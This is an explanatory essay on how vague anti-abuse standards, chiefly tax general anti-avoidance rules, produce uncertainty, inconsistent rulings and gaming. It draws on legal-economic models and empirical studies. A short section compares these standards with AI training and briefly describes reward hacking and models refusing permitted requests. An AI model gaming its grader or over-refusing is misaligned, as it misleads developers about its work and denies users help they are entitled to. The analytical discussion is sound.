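# How vague anti-abuse standards fail: uncertainty, inconsistent rulings and gaming of the adjudicator

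## What is an interpreter-enforced standard, and why use one against avoidance?

An interpreter-enforced standard is a legal command in general words, such as "drive at a reasonable speed" or "do not enter into abusive tax arrangements", whose meaning in a given case depends on whoever decides that case. Legislatures use such standards when they cannot list in advance everything they want to forbid. The best-known examples come from tax law. Australia, Canada, China, India, Ireland, New Zealand and South Africa all have a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), which is a standard despite its name. It lets the tax authority cancel the tax advantage of an abusive arrangement even when the taxpayer has followed every specific rule. Britain has one too, called a general anti-abuse rule.

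The adjudicator of a standard is whoever decides whether somebody has met it. In tax, that may be an official, a panel or a court. AI developers have a similar drafting problem because they cannot list every good and bad answer a model might give, and many now use a second model as the adjudicator to grade the first.

### Rules, standards and what they cost

Rules and standards differ in when their content is decided. A speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour is a rule. The legislature chose the number in advance, so a court only has to find out how fast the car was going. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, so the court must also decide, after the drive, whether the car's speed was reasonable for the road and weather.

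Canadian tax law contains both kinds of command. A company that loses money may carry the loss forward for up to 20 years and deduct it from later profits. If another entity acquires control of the company, the new owners may not use the old losses unless the company keeps running the same or a similar business. Control depends largely on who holds a majority of the voting shares, which anybody can count. Canada's GAAR also forbids abuse of that provision, but no similar count can establish whether abuse has occurred.

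Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist at Harvard, treated the choice between rules and standards as a question of cost in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule costs more to write because the legislature has to study the conduct and decide in advance how to treat it. A standard costs more to use because people who want to comply must predict what an adjudicator will decide, often with paid advice, and the adjudicator must work out an answer in every case. If a rule costs *F* more to write than a standard and saves *s* each time somebody consults or applies the law, the rule is cheaper over *n* uses when *n* × *s* is greater than *F*. With invented figures of $1 million for *F* and $500 for *s*, the rule is cheaper after 2,000 uses, a number that a speed limit on a busy road reaches quickly.

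Varied conduct favours a standard instead. If the conduct comes in fifty forms and each needs its own provision, the legislature incurs something like *F* fifty times, and each provision applies to only a fraction of the cases. Kaplow therefore concluded that standards suit conduct that is varied and rare. But he added that a court's published decision gives the standard some content for the next person, so a standard with many decided cases behind it comes to work much like a rule. This can take years. Canada adopted its GAAR in 1988, and its highest court released its first two decisions on it on October 19, 2005. *Symposium on Tax Avoidance After Canada Trustco and Mathew* (Alarie, Bhatia and Duff, 2005) summarises the conference that those decisions prompted.

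### Why fixed rules invite avoidance

Kaplow's comparison is simplest when the number of uses doesn't depend on the law, as with the number of cars on a road. In tax it partly does, because taxpayers can read the rules before choosing their transactions. The Canada Revenue Agency's *General anti-avoidance rule (GAAR)* acknowledges that Canadian courts have generally upheld a right to arrange one's affairs to minimise tax, though specific anti-avoidance rules and the GAAR restrict that right.

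*Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada*, decided by the Supreme Court of Canada in 2023, shows how this works against the loss rule. In 2007 the company, then called Forbes Medi-Tech, was a drug research and food additive business in financial difficulty, with about $90 million of unclaimed losses and other tax credits and too little income to set them against. The next year it signed an investment agreement with Matco Capital, a venture capital firm. The parties drafted the agreement so that Matco would not become the majority shareholder, because that would have triggered the restriction. Matco still gained considerable influence. It found a fund manager willing to use the company to raise money from the public, and the company became an investment business whose profits the old losses could shelter. It claimed nearly $65 million in deductions for 2009 to 2012. All of this complied with the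 text of the loss rule.

Parliament could have tightened the rule, say by lowering the threshold from a majority of the shares to 40%. Advisers would then have drafted agreements for 39%.

In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), David Weisbach, a tax scholar at the University of Chicago, argued for anti-abuse standards on the ground that taxpayers look for mistakes in the rules that favour them. A rule that taxes an unusual transaction wrongly does little harm while hardly anyone carries out that transaction, but the transaction stops being rare once taxpayers find the mistake. A legislature that relies on rules alone must either accept the lost revenue or write provisions for transactions almost nobody would otherwise make, which lengthens the code and gives advisers more boundaries to exploit. With a standard that overrides the rules in abusive cases, drafters can keep the rules simple, aim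 them at common transactions and leave the unusual ones to an adjudicator.

The strength of this argument depends on whether taxpayers who aren't engaged in avoidance can ignore the standard. A shopkeeper who files under simple rules and never thinks about the GAAR bears none of the compliance cost that Kaplow described. But if "abusive" is so vague that ordinary company reorganisations might count, the cost falls on people the legislature never had in mind. The Government of Canada's *Modernizing and Strengthening the General Anti-Avoidance Rule* describes the GAAR as a balance between taxpayers' need for certainty and the state's duty to protect the tax base, but doesn't say where to strike it. Drafters can't easily solve the problem by listing safe transactions. Arnold (2019), in *Protecting the Tax Base of Developing Countries*, a United Nations manual for tax officials, points out that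 such a list will almost certainly leave out something legitimate, and readers will then infer that the GAAR could apply to the missing transaction.

### The three questions in a GAAR

Arnold's detailed model GAAR requires an adjudicator to decide in turn whether the transaction produced a tax advantage, whether obtaining that advantage was its main purpose or one of its main purposes, and whether the result is contrary to the aim of the tax law. The Supreme Court of Canada set out the same sequence in *Canada Trustco* (2005), and Law360's *Supreme Court of Canada upholds taxman's GAAR crackdown* (2023) reports that the majority in *Deans Knight* kept it.

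A **tax advantage** is usually easy to establish. A deduction, credit, refund or delay in paying counts, and the authority need not work out the exact sum to decide whether the GAAR can apply. But an advantage can only be identified by comparison with an alternative. Australian courts compare the transaction with what the taxpayer would otherwise have done, and Arnold objects that this difficult hypothetical can end a case before anyone has considered purpose or abuse.

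Most GAARs contain a purpose test, and its strictness varies. A test that requires tax to be the *sole* purpose catches little, because abusive schemes tend to have some commercial purpose as well. A test that requires tax to be the *main* purpose forces the adjudicator to weigh motives against each other. In Arnold's example, tax accounts for 40% of the reasons for a transaction and two business reasons account for 30% each, so tax is the main purpose even though the business reasons together outweigh it. Arnold adds that courts do not apply the test with anything like this precision, and typically just weigh tax against business. The main-purpose test can also miss abuse, because one can argue that the main purpose of any loan is to raise money. If that argument is accepted, a company could borrow for the interest deductions and still pass.

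The widest version applies if tax was *one of* the main purposes. Britain's *Finance Act 2013* (2013) uses this version, and the test is met if it "would be reasonable to conclude" from all the circumstances that tax was such a purpose. The reasonableness test matters because taxpayers can always describe their own motives favourably. Canada recently moved to the wider version. The Government of Canada's *Income Tax Act* (1985) previously exempted a transaction arranged "primarily for bona fide purposes other than to obtain the tax benefit". Now a transaction with a mainly commercial purpose can still count as avoidance if a tax benefit was one of its main purposes, according to *Significant changes to GAAR* by the accounting firm Doane Grant Thornton. The change generally covers transactions after 2023 (EY, 2024).

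The parties to most large commercial deals consider tax, so nearly every such deal that saves tax will meet the wider test. The outcome then depends on the last question.

The adjudicator has to decide what a provision is for and whether the transaction defeats that aim. In *Deans Knight*, the majority held that the loss rule exists to stop unrelated parties from acquiring a company in order to set its unused losses against income from another business. Because Matco had obtained the functional equivalent of control, the majority found the arrangement abusive.

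In Britain, by contrast, an arrangement is abusive if, given the tax provisions concerned, entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. It favours the taxpayer because an adjudicator who finds the arrangement unreasonable must also find that no one could reasonably disagree. *Information about the general anti-abuse rule*, a factsheet from the British tax authority, HMRC, lists relevant circumstances, including contrived or abnormal steps, a loss for tax purposes much larger than the economic loss, and whether the arrangement follows a practice that HMRC had accepted.

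Asking about the aims of other provisions can also leave a GAAR with nothing to apply to. The law firm BLG's *GAAR Two Years Later* describes a GAAR as a provision of last resort, so it matters only for transactions that satisfy all the other provisions. If a court finds the purpose of those provisions in their literal words, then every transaction that satisfies the words also satisfies the purpose, and the GAAR never applies. Arnold regards this as a real danger in countries whose courts have long read tax statutes literally. India and South Africa partly avoid it with more concrete tests, such as whether the taxpayer used abnormal means. But under those tests, a scheme that spreads before the authority notices it starts to look normal, while a harmless but novel transaction looks abnormal.

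Some statutes do not include a test of whether a transaction defeats the law's policy. Arnold names Australia, Hong Kong and New Zealand, where the text of the general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) relies on purpose alone, and taxpayers have to trust officials not to use it against transactions that defeat no policy.

### Who answers them

The tax authority is the first to interpret the standard, when it decides whether to invoke the general anti-avoidance rule. In Canada an auditor must in most cases get approval from a committee of officials from the revenue agency, the finance ministry and the justice department, which meets in private. Britain also has an advisory panel of independent tax specialists. The taxpayer can then go to court, where the burden of proof varies by country. In Britain the tax authority must show that the arrangement is abusive, whereas South African law presumes a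 tax purpose until the taxpayer proves otherwise.

In *Deans Knight*, the minister denied the company's deductions. The Tax Court agreed that there was a tax benefit and that the transactions were primarily for tax avoidance, but found no abuse of the loss rule. The Federal Court of Appeal did find abuse. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed, by seven judges to one, in May 2023, about fifteen years after the company signed its agreement with Matco.

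Where a rulings office exists, it can shorten the wait. A taxpayer describes a proposed transaction and receives an advance ruling, which is a binding decision on how the authority will tax it. The taxpayer can then go ahead, change the plan or drop it. Arnold notes that some authorities would rather not rule on borderline schemes because they expect the uncertainty to deter people.

If the taxpayer loses on all three questions, the authority recalculates the tax to remove the advantage. It may also impose a penalty. In Britain the penalty is 60% of the advantage removed, for arrangements since September 15, 2016. Canada introduced a 25% penalty, with some exceptions, for transactions from June 20, 2024.

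### The counterparts in AI training

The comparison with AI concerns a common way of training language models. Developers give the model a task, a grader scores its answer, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a system that chooses outputs and receives reward for them.

The grader may be a reward model or an LLM judge. To build a reward model, developers collect preferences, typically by showing people or another AI system two answers and recording which they prefer, then train a model to give preferred answers higher scores. An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to grade answers against instructions, a reference answer or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Some criteria may be rules ("under 300 words") and others standards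 ("explains the risks adequately").

| In tax | In AI training |
|---|---|
| The aim of the legislature | What the developers want from the model |
| The written standard (a GAAR) | The rubric or other written instructions |
| The adjudicator | The reward model or LLM judge |
| The taxpayer, with advisers | The policy |
| The tax saved | The score |

The comparison between tax law and reward models is inexact. A reward model need not have a written standard behind it. It learns from many individual preferences, like a court with case law but no statute. There is usually no equivalent of the purpose test either, since a grader scores the answer and not the policy's reason for giving it. And a tax authority examines only some transactions, years later, while a grader in training typically scores every answer immediately, with no appeal.

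Relying on an interpreter can go wrong in three ways, both in tax law and in AI training. First, people may be unable to tell what the standard allows, and so give up lawful conduct or risk unlawful conduct. Similarly, a model may refuse requests that its guidelines permit. Second, adjudicators, whether human or machine, may decide the same case differently. Third, people or models may learn what the adjudicator will accept and aim for that instead of the standard's purpose. In a trained model this is called reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the developers meant the score to measure.

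## When does a vague standard make people too cautious, and when too bold?

Uncertainty about what a standard allows can make people too cautious or too bold. A driver who doesn't know where "reasonable speed" ends may stay far below any speed a court could object to. This is over-deterrence, in which people give up lawful and useful conduct for fear of a finding of breach. Another driver may speed up because the court might be lenient. This is under-deterrence, in which people go beyond what the lawmaker meant to allow because a finding of breach is unlikely or would bring only a small penalty.

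Economists still mostly analyse the problem with a model that Richard Craswell and John Calfee introduced in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984). They worked through the algebra for the US Federal Trade Commission's economics bureau in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) and published a final version as *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

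### Escaping liability and buying safety

One of their examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway profits from taking more risk, either by running more trains or by spending less on spark arresters. If *x* is the amount of risky activity, the railway gains *B*(*x*) and the neighbours' expected cost is *L*(*x*). The best amount for everyone combined, *x*∗, is the point at which one more unit adds as much to the cost as to the gain. In symbols, *B*′(*x*∗) = *L*′(*x*∗), where the prime means "rate of increase".

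A court then compares *x* with a threshold. The railway pays nothing if *x* is at or below the threshold, but if *x* is above it, the railway pays the whole of *L*(*x*), including harm it would have caused even at a lawful level. If the court puts the threshold at *x*∗ and the railway knows this, the railway raises *x* to *x*∗ and no further.

Now suppose the railway learns the threshold only after it has acted. Beforehand it can estimate *F*(*x*), the chance that the threshold will turn out to lie below *x*, which is also its chance of liability. Its expected net gain is *B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*) × *L*(*x*). A small increase in *x* changes that gain at the rate *B*′(*x*) − *F*(*x*) × *L*′(*x*) − *F*′(*x*) × *L*(*x*). At the best level *B*′ equals *L*′, so the expression becomes:

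(1 − *F*(*x*∗)) × *L*′(*x*∗) − *F*′(*x*∗) × *L*(*x*∗)

If this is positive, the railway profits by going past the best level. If it is negative, the railway profits by stopping short.

The term before the minus sign encourages excess because an extra unit of activity costs the neighbours *L*′, but with probability 1 − *F* the railway escapes liability and they bear that cost themselves. The term after it encourages caution because an extra unit also raises the chance of liability by *F*′. A liable railway pays for all the harm, so it has a reason to cut back to reduce that chance. Calfee and Craswell observed that earlier models of deterrence typically overlooked this second effect because they assumed that the chance of punishment depended on the amount of policing, not on how bad the conduct was.

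An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects trade off. Let *B*(*x*) = 10 ln *x*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Let *L*(*x*) = *x*, so each unit causes other people a loss of 1. The best level is then 10. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10 − *w* and 10 + *w*, so a larger *w* means a vaguer standard.

| Vagueness (*w*) | Activity chosen | Chance of liability |
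|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% |
| 1 | 9 | 0% |
| 2 | 8 | 0% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8% |
| 4 | 8 | 25% |
| 5 | 8.4 | 34% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |

Actors are most overcautious when the standard is moderately vague. When *w* is 1, cutting back from 10 to 9 removes a 50% chance of liability. That is well worth doing, but the actor needs to give up only one unit, since no court would object to 9. When *w* is 2, eliminating the risk means giving up two units, which is still worthwhile. When *w* is 3, it would mean retreating to 7, and the actor prefers to stop at 7.5 and accept a one-in-twelve chance of liability. As *w* increases further, each unit given up reduces the risk by less, while the chance of escaping liability matters as much as ever. When *w* reaches 10, the two effects cancel.

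The return to 10 is not much of a success, though, because an actor who does exactly the right amount now has an even chance of having to pay 10 for it.

The court in this example is as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Calfee and Craswell showed that such balanced errors can still distort behaviour, although some earlier writers had suggested they would have no net effect. The direction of the distortion depends partly on how much harm remains at the best level of care. If a firm ought to reduce the risk of an accident almost to zero, its expected liability at that level is tiny, so it gains little from extra safety and will be too bold. If substantial harm remains at the best level, as it does here, the fear of paying for all of it is more likely to make the firm too cautious.

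### Audits and slight breaches

So far every actor has ended up in court. Suppose instead that the authority audits half of them at random, with *w* at 5. The expected payment halves at every level of activity, and an actor who would have stopped at 8.4 now goes to 11.3. An audit rate of two-thirds happens to produce exactly 10. At 40%, the actor's best choice jumps to 25, ignoring the standard altogether, because although the actor would certainly lose if audited, there is a 60% chance of no audit.

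Tax authorities also watch some taxpayers more closely than others. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, contrasts the high-profile tax-free deal that the US Internal Revenue Service is bound to examine with the many transactions it will probably never look at. The same standard can therefore make a listed company too cautious if it expects an audit every year, and a private partnership too bold if it expects none. Rewording the standard won't easily fix this, because stricter or looser wording will tend to move both in the same direction.

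The size of the penalty for a slight breach matters just as much. In the model, an actor who barely exceeds the threshold pays the whole of *L*(*x*), and fear of that sudden charge is the only source of caution. Calfee and Craswell compared this with a rule under which the actor pays only for the excess, *L*(*x*) minus the cost at the threshold. A slight breach then costs almost nothing, the term *F*′(*x*∗) × *L*(*x*∗) disappears, and only the encouragement to excess remains. In the example, with every actor audited, the actor now chooses 10.8 when *w* is 1, 12.8 when *w* is 5 and 14.1 when *w* is 10. Vagueness makes people bolder at every level under this rule, though a charge for slight breaches set between those of the two rules could in principle balance the effects.

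A GAAR is closer to the harsher rule, because a scheme that just fails the test loses its entire tax advantage and may also incur a penalty. Tax planners therefore have good reason to worry about how far to go. Where there is no penalty, they have much less reason to avoid schemes altogether, because a taxpayer who loses the advantage ends up roughly where they would have been without the scheme, apart from fees and interest.

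### The chance of passing

Nobody can say that somebody is too cautious or too bold without knowing the best level, and in tax nobody knows it. Raskolnikov, a tax professor at Columbia who has also practised, points out that there is no theory of the optimal corporate reorganisation. The condition *B*′ = *L*′ also does not identify the best level when the taxpayer's gain is simply the treasury's loss. Raskolnikov proposes measuring the probability that a position will survive review, which lawyers already estimate, and calls this probabilistic compliance.

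Suppose a company can sell a business free of tax, a benefit of $100 million, if it transfers "substantially all" of its assets. Its lawyers might guess that the phrase requires 60%, think the threshold is probably between 50% and 70%, and be almost certain it is between 40% and 80%. As the company transfers a larger share, its chance of success therefore rises slowly at first, steeply around 60% and slowly again near 80%. The company weighs that chance against the cost of giving up more assets.

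Raskolnikov then reran one of Craswell and Calfee's simulations, in which the best level of activity is 500 and the possible thresholds form a bell curve around it. As the standard deviation of the curve rose from 1 to 100, the chosen level of activity fell from 497 to 407. It returned to 500 at a standard deviation of 400 and reached 626 at 1,000, the same dip and recovery as in the table above. Over the same four standard deviations, the chance of passing kept falling, from nearly 100% to 82%, then 50%, then 45%. By the economist's measure, an actor who picks 500 under a very vague standard behaves as well as one who picks 500 under a clear rule, but a lawyer would tell the first actor that the chance of passing is only 50%.

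Raskolnikov found that clearer law went with safer positions in all forty of the simulations with balanced uncertainty, though in nine of them the pattern reversed at the highest levels of vagueness. He sets those levels aside as unrealistic, because somebody who made no effort to comply would still have had at least an 8% chance of passing. That seems fair for "substantially all", but less obviously so for a new GAAR in a country whose courts read tax statutes literally, where a blatant scheme might well have such a chance. He also acknowledges that simulations are not a proof.

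The result matters for tax authorities that leave borderline schemes unclear as a deterrent. Raskolnikov thinks such officials confuse how far a company stays from the legal line with how likely it is to be on the right side of it. In his illustration, a company reduces its compliance effort from 0.60 to 0.55, on a scale of 0 to 1, when vagueness falls from moderate to low. An official might read this as growing aggression, but the chance that the company's position is lawful rises from 84% to 98% because the company has a better idea of where the line is.

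Whether this refutes the officials depends on what they want. If they want people to take positions that are probably lawful, he is right that vagueness works against them. But if they just want taxpayers to attempt less, moderate vagueness does achieve that, though it also deters some transactions that nobody would have objected to.

### What the market for advice does

Most companies buy their estimate of *F*(*x*) from lawyers, and Raskolnikov argues that the market for this advice gradually makes clients bolder even when the law stays the same.

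One reason people become too bold is false certainty. Lawyers who work on a new standard talk to each other, settle on a common reading and turn it into a rule of thumb. They then consider a narrower range of answers possible, although no court or official has clarified the standard. Their clients respond as they would to a real clarification, by moving closer to the legal limit. In Raskolnikov's illustration, a company may believe its position is 98% likely to be safe when the true chance is 63%.

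The other reason is pressure from clients, who prefer the cheapest reading. Suppose lawyers first advise that a transfer of 80% of the assets "should" qualify, meaning a probability of roughly 65% to 85%. Some deals go ahead and the authority doesn't challenge them, perhaps because it hasn't had time to look. Lawyers take the silence for approval. They now advise that 80% "will" qualify, meaning about 85% to 95%, and begin to give "should" opinions for smaller transfers. Raskolnikov calls this a one-way ratchet and gives an example in which the true chance of success falls from 91% to 19% while the lawyers' confidence stays the same.

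He describes the 19% as rather extreme and the whole discussion as somewhat speculative, because it rests on his years in practice and conversations with other experts. Communications between lawyers and clients are privileged, so better evidence would be hard to get. The argument also depends on the assumption that market practice doesn't change the authority's own view of the law. That is doubtful in Britain, where HMRC's past acceptance of a practice can count under the GAAR.

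If he is right, though, the direction of the error can change over time. A standard may over-deter when it is new and people are nervous, then under-deter ten years later, even if the legislature hasn't changed the wording. An authority can interrupt this process by clarifying the standard or by announcing that its silence doesn't mean approval. US officials have taken the second approach by reminding practitioners that they don't recognise the Wall Street Rule, the belief that the Internal Revenue Service cannot attack a treatment that the market has long accepted.

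### Why firms may dislike vagueness anyway

Vagueness can reduce a firm's expected net gain even when it barely changes the firm's conduct. In the worked example, the actor's expected net gain is 23.0 when the threshold is known, 18.4 when *w* is 5 and 18.0 when *w* is 10, although the actor's activity is the same when *w* is 10 as when the threshold is known. Raskolnikov's simulations nearly always gave the same result. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, by Baker and Raskolnikov, proves when it must hold.

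Their answer depends on targeted enforcement, the practice of pursuing the worst violations first. They consider a livestock feedlot that faces stricter regulation under the US Clean Water Act if an official decides it is a "significant contributor of pollutants". The feedlot chooses what share of its waste to capture, and the chance of enforcement equals the amount by which it falls short.

Suppose the feedlot captures 50% of its waste. If the standard certainly requires 60%, the shortfall is 10 percentage points and the chance of enforcement is 10%. Now suppose the standard is equally likely to require 40% or 80%. The average requirement is still 60%, but the chance of enforcement is zero if the official is lenient and 30% if the official is strict, or 15% on average. The average chance rises because the feedlot gets no credit for exceeding the lenient requirement by 10 points. The feedlot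 may respond by capturing a little more waste or a little less, but Baker and Raskolnikov prove that it still ends up worse off than under the certain standard.

The same arithmetic applies if enforcement is certain but the fine grows with the shortfall. It doesn't apply to uncertainty about inspections. A feedlot that thinks the inspection rate is equally likely to be 20% or 40% expects to pay the same as at a known rate of 30%. An authority that wants to keep taxpayers uncertain therefore does less damage by hiding its audit plans than by hiding how it interprets the law.

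Baker and Raskolnikov's theorem covers the firm's costs, not whether the firm is too cautious. The earlier model partly answers that question. If an authority mostly ignores slight breaches, the expected penalty climbs gradually from zero, just as it does when an actor pays only for the excess. Targeted enforcement should then weaken the fear of narrowly missing the standard, which caused the over-deterrence. Firms could be right that vague law is expensive and still go further than the legislature wanted.

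The theorem fits a survey that Baker and Raskolnikov cite, in which three-quarters of 2,580 businesses said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. But *Regulating emerging technologies*, a preprint on the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, found that large AI developers often preferred uncertainty.

Firms may also gain from vagueness when they need permission before acting. Suppose a cautious official approves a plan with a probability equal to the margin by which it exceeds the standard. A feedlot that proposes to capture 70% has a 10% chance of approval if the standard is known to be 60%. If the standard is equally likely to be 40% or 80%, the chance is 30% or zero, so 15% on average. An office that gives advance rulings might well behave like this, though Baker and Raskolnikov concede that such caution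 is difficult to prove and rely on private conversations with former officials. Their model also assumes that nobody acts without approval, but a taxpayer can often act without a ruling and take the risk.

### Can vagueness be useful?

Craswell and Calfee assumed that everyone gains the same amount and causes the same amount of harm. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, dropped that assumption and found an argument for vagueness.

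In the model, people have different costs of taking care, and the law requires the amount that would be best for the average person, set here at 1. With the functions used, someone whose cost is a quarter of the average ought to take 2, and someone whose cost is three times the average ought to take about 0.6. If everyone knows the standard, both take exactly 1, because the first has no reason to do more and the second would rather comply than pay for accidents. Only people with costs above four times the average ignore the standard, and they make up less than 5% of the population in the model's illustration.

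Vagueness breaks up this bunching. No single level of care guarantees that a person will avoid liability, so each person weighs the burden of taking a little more care against the reduction in risk. People who can take care more easily take more of it. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci call this the smoothing channel, and they credit tax scholars, including Weisbach, with noticing a similar effect when a vague test replaces a sharp line between two tax categories.

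The benefit of vagueness depends heavily on how much there is. In their simulation, a small amount raises the total cost of accidents and precautions because most people become too careful, as in the table above. A larger amount brings the total down almost to the ideal, but a very large amount pushes it above the level under a clear rule because hardly anyone then takes enough care. In the published version, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2026) explain that vagueness worsens the incentives of people with middling costs and improves those of people at the extremes, so the overall effect depends on how many there are of each. A legislature would need to know a good deal about its population to aim for the right amount, and would then have to keep vagueness at that level. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, argued that large swings between certainty and uncertainty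 are likely to be worse than a steady, moderate level of doubt.

Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci also describe a projection channel, which works through people's beliefs. People who don't know how much care is reasonable for the average person will sensibly use their own situation as a clue. Those who find care easy infer that others do too, so they expect a demanding standard and take more care, which is what the law would ideally require of them.

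This channel looks unpromising for anti-abuse standards. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's own example is a law against "abnormally dangerous" activities. People who regularly do dangerous things will regard too much as normal, and so will underestimate their risk of a penalty. An adviser whose clients all use abnormal means could make the same mistake under a GAAR that asks whether a taxpayer's means were abnormal. People may also persuade themselves that whatever benefits them is lawful. And the channel works only while people are wrong about the law, so it may weaken as they gain experience.

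### Risk and knowledge

The models mostly treat the actor as risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between a certain loss of 5 and an even chance of losing 10. That is a plausible description of a large company whose shareholders hold many other investments, but a poor one of a family business that could lose everything in one dispute. Calfee and Craswell showed that, when a breach means paying the full cost, risk aversion makes actors more cautious. In the worked example, a risk-averse actor would stop short of 10 even when *w* is 10.

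How far short is hard to calculate. Raskolnikov notes that a move towards safety changes both the average outcome and the spread of outcomes, and that standard shortcuts for pricing risk work well only for small risks or special distributions. Lawyers' probability estimates are also uncertain. A lawyer who puts the chance at 95% is usually confident in that figure, but one who says 50% might agree that it could be 40% or 60%, and a nervous client may treat that uncertainty as another reason to hold back.

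Craswell and Calfee also assume that everybody knows how likely each possible threshold is, though nobody knows the actual one. People can then work out how much each extra degree of caution would reduce their risk. But a taxpayer who has never heard of the GAAR will not respond to its vagueness at all, and one who has heard only alarming stories may become far too cautious.

Raskolnikov puts the chance of detection well below 10% for many US transactions under vague tax standards. His model implies that a rational taxpayer who knew these odds would spend nothing on compliance beyond what it takes to avoid prison. Yet many taxpayers, including very sophisticated ones, take much safer positions on items that the Internal Revenue Service will almost certainly never examine. Raskolnikov admits that his model cannot explain why.

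## How much legitimate activity do anti-abuse standards deter?

Craswell and Calfee showed that a vague standard can deter lawful conduct, but their model can't establish how often a real GAAR does so. That requires data, which are hard to interpret. If companies avoid less tax after a country adopts a GAAR, the GAAR is working. Over-deterrence occurs only when companies also give up something legitimate, such as a factory or an ordinary reorganisation.

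Even a cancelled factory may not count as legitimate activity deterred by an anti-abuse standard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign company will build a factory only if it returns at least 9% a year after tax. The factory would earn 11% before tax, which leaves 8.25% at the normal tax rate of 25% and 9.9% at a rate of 10%. If the 10% rate depends on an abusive scheme, a GAAR ends the scheme and the company cancels the factory. The country loses real activity because the company would have to pay more tax, but the legislature never meant to offer the lower rate.

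Now suppose the 10% rate comes from a relief that the legislature wants companies to use. The company would build the factory if the law were clear. But if its lawyers see more than about a 55% chance that officials will use the GAAR to deny the relief, the expected return drops below 9%. With a penalty of 60% of the tax saved, as in Britain, that threshold falls to about 34%. Cancelling this factory is over-deterrence, but the two cancelled factories look the same in investment statistics.

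### Tax avoidance after a GAAR

The most direct evidence on general anti-avoidance rules (GAARs) concerns avoidance. *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2024) uses stacked difference-in-differences to study companies in countries that adopted or strengthened a GAAR. This method creates a separate dataset for each change in the law, then stacks the datasets to estimate an average effect. If avoidance falls by 5 points in a country that changed its law and by 2 points over the same years in countries that didn't, the estimated effect of that change is 3 points.

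Cowx and Kerr found a statistically and economically significant fall in tax avoidance. Avoidance fell among both domestic and multinational companies, and after both new and strengthened GAARs. It fell more among companies that had previously avoided more tax, as one would expect if GAARs mainly affect the companies they target.

The fall was also larger where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof, but this result is harder to interpret. A company with an abusive scheme is more likely to lose if it has to prove its case, but so is a company with a lawful arrangement and poor records. Researchers commonly measure avoidance by comparing a company's tax with its profit, and that ratio rises whether the company gives up a sham loan or a relief it was entitled to. A fall in measured avoidance can therefore include legitimate activity that the rule deterred.

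The effect of a GAAR can also be hard to isolate within a single country. Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, followed 517 Chinese companies from 2006 to 2010. Avoidance fell after China's GAAR took effect on January 1, 2008, but other strict tax legislation arrived with it, and they attribute the fall to the new legislation as a whole. They also found that large international auditors and directors with tax expertise restrained avoidance less after the change, apparently because the GAAR had partly replaced those checks.

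### Foreign investment after a GAAR

Investment data come closer to measuring legitimate activity. *Anti-tax avoidance rules and the real effects on foreign direct investment* (Cowx and Kerr, working paper, 2026) examines investments that give a foreign owner control of a business or significant influence over it. It uses International Monetary Fund figures for 2010 to 2019 on 33 host countries, all members of the OECD or the G20, and leaves out tax havens. Each observation is one year's growth in the investment that one country's residents hold in another, such as German investment in Poland.

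The GAAR part of the study covers four countries that adopted a GAAR (Britain, Denmark, Greece and India) and eight that strengthened an existing one. Cowx and Kerr compared each country with others that hadn't yet made such a change, from two years before the change to two years after. Growth in foreign investment fell by 9.7 to 11.6 percentage points relative to the comparison countries, depending on how the model treats tax rates. That is a large effect, since average growth in the sample was about 3% a year.

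The study isolates the effect of GAARs fairly well. Countries often change several tax rules at once. Greece, for example, introduced a GAAR, a limit on interest deductions and documentation rules in 2014. But the fall remained significant when Cowx and Kerr dropped overlapping changes, and when they controlled for the other rules.

Much foreign investment passes through companies with few or no staff and no production, and a GAAR is supposed to discourage some of that. Growth still fell by 9.3 points when such companies were excluded, so the fall does not consist only of paper transactions. The figures are partly estimates, because not every country reports investment through such companies separately. "Real" here means only that the business has some substance, so the factory in the example above counts as real even when it depends on an abusive scheme.

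Cowx and Kerr regard the fall as consistent with both uncertainty and higher tax, and don't separate the two effects. Their results for limits on interest deductions, which are mostly numerical rules, allow a rough comparison. For instance, a company loses deductions if its debt exceeds a set multiple of its equity or its interest exceeds a set percentage of its income. After countries adopted these limits, investment growth fell by 7.4 to 8.0 points.

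Comparing GAARs with numerical limits suggests that much of the investment lost after a GAAR would have been lost even if the rule had been perfectly clear. If vagueness were the main cause, investment should fall much less after a numerical limit. The two falls differ by only about two to four points, and the margins of error are wide enough for chance to explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the two estimates cover different countries and years.

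Comparing countries doesn't settle whether higher tax alone explains the fall or uncertainty also contributed. The fall was 11.0 points in countries with low tax rates and 8.4 in countries with high rates, a difference that isn't statistically significant. If higher tax were the whole explanation, the fall might be largest in high-tax countries, where avoidance saves more. But Cowx and Kerr suggest that low-tax countries attract the investors who care most about tax and can move most easily, which would explain a large fall there even without uncertainty.

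The estimate may also overstate the loss. If an investor responds to a GAAR by moving a planned factory to a comparison country, the factory counts twice, as a loss in one place and a gain in the other. Some investment seems to have moved this way after the OECD launched its international campaign against profit shifting in 2013, when growth in foreign investment rose by almost 6 points in poorer countries relative to richer ones. That result is for the whole campaign, so it can't show where investors went after a particular GAAR.

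Cowx and Kerr cite an earlier study, Erokhin (2023), which used an index of the overall strength of each country's anti-avoidance rules and found no significant effect on foreign investment. Their own method suits the question better because it follows each country through a change in the law on a known date. But two years is a short time, and investors may hold back until the first decisions under a new GAAR show how officials use it. If they then return, the lasting loss would be smaller.

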